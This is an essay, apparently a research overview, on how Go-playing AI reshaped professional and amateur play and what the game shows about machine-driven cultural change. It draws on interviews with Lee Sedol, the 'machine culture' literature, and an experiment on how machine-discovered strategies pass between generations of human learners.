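In The Blue Roof's *Lee Se-dol, Go Champion, Looks Back on Defeating AI*, Lee Sedol grants that AlphaGo found moves that people hadn't considered because of convention, but he thinks its overall effect on Go was negative. He says Go used to be a search for the best path and then "became a game with a predetermined answer". In The Star's *Defeated by AI, a legend in the board game Go warns* (2024), he adds that people admire originality much less than they used to. Digital Watch's *How AI changed the way Go players think* reports that many players and fans find the new openings repetitive.

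Lee's complaint is about what players now express in their games, and he does not think they have become worse. In September 2026 he compared the difference in strength between himself and Shin Jin-seo to that between earth and heaven, and said Go had shown how quickly people improve when they study and understand AI (장, 2026, *알파고 이후 AI 고도화… 쓸수록 새로운 '인간의 수' 나온다*).

The figures on corner patterns support him about the opening. Players have more room for a personal style later in the game. *The ProfessionAl Go annotation datasEt (PAGE)* (2022), a collection of professional games with engine evaluations, shows that agreement with the engine rose sharply after 2016 in the first 50 moves but much more slowly after that. Players also now have more thinking time left for these later moves.

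Preparation can fail even earlier if the opponent plays an unexpected move. Shin had prepared for KataGo's likely openings before the first game of his 2026 match, but the program's third move surprised him. He said that his preparation came to nothing within two moves and that he had even felt like asking to start again, according to 羊城晚报's *第三次围棋“人机大战”开打* (2026). His handicap also made professionals' usual openings for even games less useful to him.

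Whether players still have recognisable styles is harder to measure than whether they use the same corner patterns. In chess, *Mixture of Masters* (Frisoni, Molfetta and colleagues, 2026) trained separate language models to imitate ten grandmasters. It notes that researchers have identified amateurs from their moves, but that grandmasters are harder to tell apart because they know many kinds of position and often choose the same accurate move. Some of that overlap would exist without engines. A fair test in Go would compare how well a program can identify professionals from their middle-game moves alone in games from before and after 2017.

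## Go as evidence that machines can change human culture

Researchers outside Go cite the game because they think it shows that a human community can adopt a machine's way of doing something. In *Machine culture* (2023), Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues argue that intelligent machines now affect variation, transmission and selection in cultural evolution. They use Go to illustrate variation. AlphaGo developed new strategies by playing itself, and these "soon entered human culture".

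Later papers use the example in much the same way. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) cites Move 37 as a strategy "alien" to human culture. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (Guilbeault, Srinivasa Desikan and Evans, 2026) calls the move "the canonical example" and cites Shin and colleagues (2023) for the claim that it spurred novelty and quality in human play. That claim overstates the effect of one move, since Korean professionals hardly improved in the year and a half after they saw it, and began to do so only once they could train with engines.

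### The argument in steps

The argument from Go to culture in general depends on five claims:

1. A machine produced something new.
2. People adopted it.
3. People pass it on to one another.
4. It would last without the machine.
5. The same can happen outside games.

If the first four are true, Go is a case of machine-driven cultural change, meaning that something a machine produced started a lasting change in what a human community does.

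The best-supported claim is that humans adopted the machines' moves, since professionals quickly took up the engines' corner patterns. The claim that these moves were new is less secure. *Machine culture* presents the machines' contribution as variation, or producing new moves, but with the early 3-3 invasion it was mostly selection, or changing which known moves players chose.

Brinkmann and colleagues also write that people went on to develop moves unlike both earlier human moves and AlphaGo's, which led to "an even broader range of traits". Shin and colleagues' results on novel moves are consistent with this, but players may have learned those moves from engines too, even the ones that differ from KataGo's first choice. Professionals also now concentrate on fewer patterns in the corners, which is hard to reconcile with a broader range.

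### Learning from the engine or from each other

*Machine culture* defines culture as information that can affect people's behaviour and that they acquire "from other individuals via social transmission". A move that a student learns from a teacher fits this definition, but a move that a professional learns from an engine fits only if the engine counts as an individual. Brinkmann and colleagues would probably count it as one, because they describe the use of ChatGPT as social learning from machines.

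This distinction affects whether the change would last. If every player learns a habit separately from the same program, the habit can continue without players passing it on to each other, but it may disappear if the program is no longer available.

The timing of Korean professionals' improvement suggests that they learned directly from engines. But a player who keeps meeting the 3-3 invasion in tournaments has to learn to answer it, whatever an engine recommends. Professionals also concentrate on a few patterns even though engines rate many early moves almost equally, which suggests that players copy one another. They could also favor the same patterns because the engine's display marks a single move as best.

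Researchers could try to separate the two routes with the kind of model Beheim and colleagues used for the 4-4 opening. They would include the engine's rating of a move alongside the player's own habits and other professionals' choices, and see how well each predicts the player's moves.

### If the engines disappeared

Go cannot show whether the new openings would survive without engines, because players have had engines for as long as they have used these openings. According to 장, professionals used to spend the day before a match resting or looking through game records, whereas they now practise with engines until shortly before play. They play the match itself without an engine, but this only tests whether one person can remember the knowledge for a few hours, not whether it would reach the next generation.

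If engines disappeared, players would probably not forget the moves, which are in thousands of game records, but they would find it harder to tell which moves are good. Suppose a new corner pattern raises a player's chance of winning from 50% to 52%. Over *n* games, the standard error of the observed share of wins is about 0.5/√*n*, so it takes 2,500 games for the two-point advantage to reach twice the standard error. Players would therefore need thousands of games to be reasonably confident that the pattern helped, while an engine gives its estimate in seconds. Without engines, expert opinion would again have more influence, as it did in Go Seigen's day.

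### An experiment with generations of learners

In *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture*, Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026) tested whether what people learned from machines persisted after the machines were taken away. Their 1,155 participants moved through networks of 12 positions joined by links. Each link raised, lowered or did not change their score, and they could see only the links leading out of their current position.

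Everyone had ten moves per network. A player who always avoided losses could earn at most 10 × 200 = 2,000 points. A better strategy was to accept three losses of 50 points early on, which opened up links worth 400 points each:

7 × 400 − 3 × 50 = 2,650

The researchers expected people to miss this strategy because people tend to avoid losses. A small learning program found it in about five minutes of training on 1,000 networks.

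The experiment had 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. In half of the populations, three players in the first generation were machines, and all the other players were people. From the second generation on, participants saw the average scores of five players from the previous generation and chose one to learn from. They knew that some players might be machines but not which ones. They watched the chosen player's moves, repeated them, and then tried the same network alone. Afterwards they solved new networks for the next generation to watch.

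Only one of the 600 people in the all-human populations discovered the better strategy, and four others learned it from that person. In all 15 populations that began with machines, at least one person in the next generation learned it. People in nine of these populations were still using it in the last generation, although nobody after the second generation had watched a machine. In each later generation of the 15 populations, about 30% to 50% of participants wrote that they accepted losses on purpose, so many had understood the strategy.

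The other six populations lost the strategy. Participants in populations with machines scored about 405 points more per network than those in all-human populations in the second generation, but only 229 more in the last. Five generations are too few to show whether the advantage would have levelled off. By the end, every participant in the populations with machines could trace a line of teachers back to a machine, even in the populations that had lost the strategy.

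Brinkmann and colleagues name three conditions for a machine's strategy to cause lasting change. People must be unlikely to find the strategy themselves, able to learn it and pass it on, and able to see that it works better. In pilot experiments, people found simpler strategies unaided and could not pass on strategies that required long, exact sequences. The researchers adjusted the task until it fell between these extremes. Their result shows that a machine's discovery can persist among people after the machine is gone, but not how often discoveries outside the experiment meet the conditions.

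Other work by the group suggests that these conditions are hard to meet. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Sample Project*, people in a 2022 experiment copied a machine's better solution, but later learners did not adopt it. *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the 2026 paper, also includes a simulation in which the machines' lasting effect disappeared if learners chose their teachers at random instead of picking the best performer.

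Go meets some of the conditions better than others. Corner patterns are easy to pass on, but their advantage is hard to see. The better strategy in the experiment raised the maximum score by almost a third, whereas a corner pattern might improve a player's chance of winning by a percentage point or two. This makes Go players less likely to keep the right moves without engines. But they have the help of books, teachers and a much larger community, while the experiment's participants learned only from demonstrations, in generations of eight.

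### Copying without understanding

A teacher who began working at an online Go school in 2020 draws a much more pessimistic lesson from Go. The school's practice league had no prizes or ratings, yet the teacher estimates that about half the students used an engine in at least one game and that one in ten did so regularly. Most had not planned to cheat, but they got stuck, looked at the program running on their second screen and played its move. They still felt that the games were their own and that the engine was helping them express their ideas.

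The teacher thinks players are giving up their part in the culture of Go without noticing. It is easier to recognise a good move than to find one, just as it is easier to follow a proof than to write one. Once the engine has shown a move, it looks natural, and players feel they have learned something. They also have less to discuss with each other when the moves aren't their own, and an engine can't replace a person in that conversation because it doesn't explain its choices.

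antti (2020), in *Impact of Go AI on the Professional Go World*, an essay by another Go teacher, reports similar behaviour. Some students used engines in lesson games against their own teachers, although they were paying to learn. The essay also admits to the temptation to check an engine during training games.

One reply is that players copied moves they didn't understand long before engines. When a master won with a new opening, others took it up and worked out the reasons later, if at all. Beheim and colleagues' study of the 4-4 opening shows how closely many professionals followed what others were playing. But a player who copied a master had to work out the next moves without help as soon as the opponent did something unexpected, and soon discovered what they had not understood. Someone who keeps an engine open during the game can avoid finding out, but professionals in a tournament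 can't do this, so the pessimistic reading fits online amateurs much better than professionals.

The cheating may also have more to do with weak enforcement than with engines. The online teacher found that cameras stopped almost all of it in important tournaments, even though a determined cheat could have got around them. The estimates from one school also don't show that students who use engines learn less than those who don't. Testing that would require comparing how well similar students play unaided after studying with or without engines.

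Shallow copying may be a phase. antti compares professionals to ancient Greek mathematicians given a graphing calculator, who will play with it for a while before life returns to something like normal. 장 reports that Lee Sedol said in September 2026 that players, after years of studying engines, understood them much better and were starting to play a distinctly human kind of Go again. Lee thinks a player who understands even three out of ten engine moves can be among the best. He gave no figures, and the data on corner patterns end in 2021. If he is right, more recent games should show professionals using a wider range of patterns again.

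### Careers, teaching and access

Lee retired in 2019. The Decoder's *Former Go champion Lee Sedol still seems to be struggling* says he retired because he believed AI was unbeatable, and quotes him telling The New York Times that losing to it meant "my entire world was collapsing". He explained his decision more fully in an August 2026 interview with 연 (2026), *나도 AI로 직업을 잃은 사람...당황할 필요없다*. He had wanted to advance Go technique and inspire others by showing them the way forward. Once players had to understand and follow engines, he felt that he could no longer do this and that his work had lost its meaning.

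Lee jokes that he was the first person to lose his job to AI. He lost the role of the player whose new ideas everyone else studies, which Go Seigen had in the 1930s and Takemiya had in the 1970s. No engine took his place in tournaments, and other professionals still make a living from playing.

Go engines may also have reduced teachers' income. Lee Hajin, a professional player, wrote in 2020 that demand for private lessons and teaching games with professionals had plummeted. antti finds this plausible, especially in Asia, and says some teachers may now struggle to make a living. Neither gives figures, and the pandemic was disrupting lessons at the same time. Engines did not cause every loss. Lee Hajin recalls living and studying at her teacher's home with other students, but according to the essay this custom declined in the 2000s, possibly because of smaller families and stricter child welfare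 laws.

Teachers can still explain why one move is better than another and teach principles that help students avoid repeating the same kind of mistake. In the South China Morning Post's *Can't beat the machine?*, Ke Jie tells players in Hong Kong that AI can help them but that they should also learn from people.

Engines have widened access to strong training for players outside Asia as well as for women. antti thinks engines make it possible for someone from outside Asia to become world champion one day.

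### Outside games

Brinkmann and colleagues acknowledge that games are still a rare example of machines changing how people solve problems. They contrast Go with AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes. AlphaFold makes superhuman predictions, but in their view people have not learned new intuitions from it. Biologists who use it do some of their work differently but still need the program to make the predictions, so whether it has changed culture depends on what counts as cultural change.

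*Machine culture* also contrasts AlphaGo, which could discover strategies by trial and error, with language models, which in 2023 mainly learned to reproduce what people had written. Developers have since trained language models by trial and error too, so the contrast is now weaker. Brinkmann and colleagues also note that it is difficult to separate the influence of algorithms from that of institutions, communication technology and ordinary social learning. This is harder in most other fields because few have a record as long as Go's of what people did before the machines arrived.

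Go also has a fixed aim and a clear score. AlphaGo and Lee both played to control more of the board, so human players could adopt AlphaGo's moves without changing their goal. The game shows that machines can change how people pursue a goal, but it provides much less evidence about whether machines can change what people value.

The third condition in the experiment has the same limit, because people can see that a strategy works better only if they agree on what counts as better. Two parents who disagree about whether a school should put obedience or independence first have no equivalent of a win rate to settle it. If machines change people's values, they probably do it in other ways, such as persuasion or control over what people see. For example, Brinkmann and colleagues suggest that social media algorithms may make moral outrage seem more acceptable by showing people more of it.

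Guilbeault and colleagues ask how value systems evolve when AI systems draft messages, settle disputes and direct attention. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit and colleagues argue that culture as a whole has stayed roughly compatible with human interests partly because it depends on people, and that this could change as AI systems produce and spread more of it.

Go suggests how new methods might indirectly affect values. Lee Sedol learned the game as an art with no right answers and says players now study from an answer sheet. He also thinks people admire originality less. This could happen without anyone arguing against originality, because players who wanted to win had a reason to learn the engine's openings and risked falling behind if they kept to their own.

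The pressure may be weaker than Lee suggests. A reader of antti's essay notes that openings engines rate poorly are often only a percentage point or two worse, and that a player who has studied such an opening may gain more than that when the opponent doesn't know it. Another reader asks why Go should be less of an art because the answer comes from a machine instead of a human master. antti reports still playing for the same reasons, despite the engines. Game records cannot settle the disagreement, because they show which moves players chose but not what they admired.
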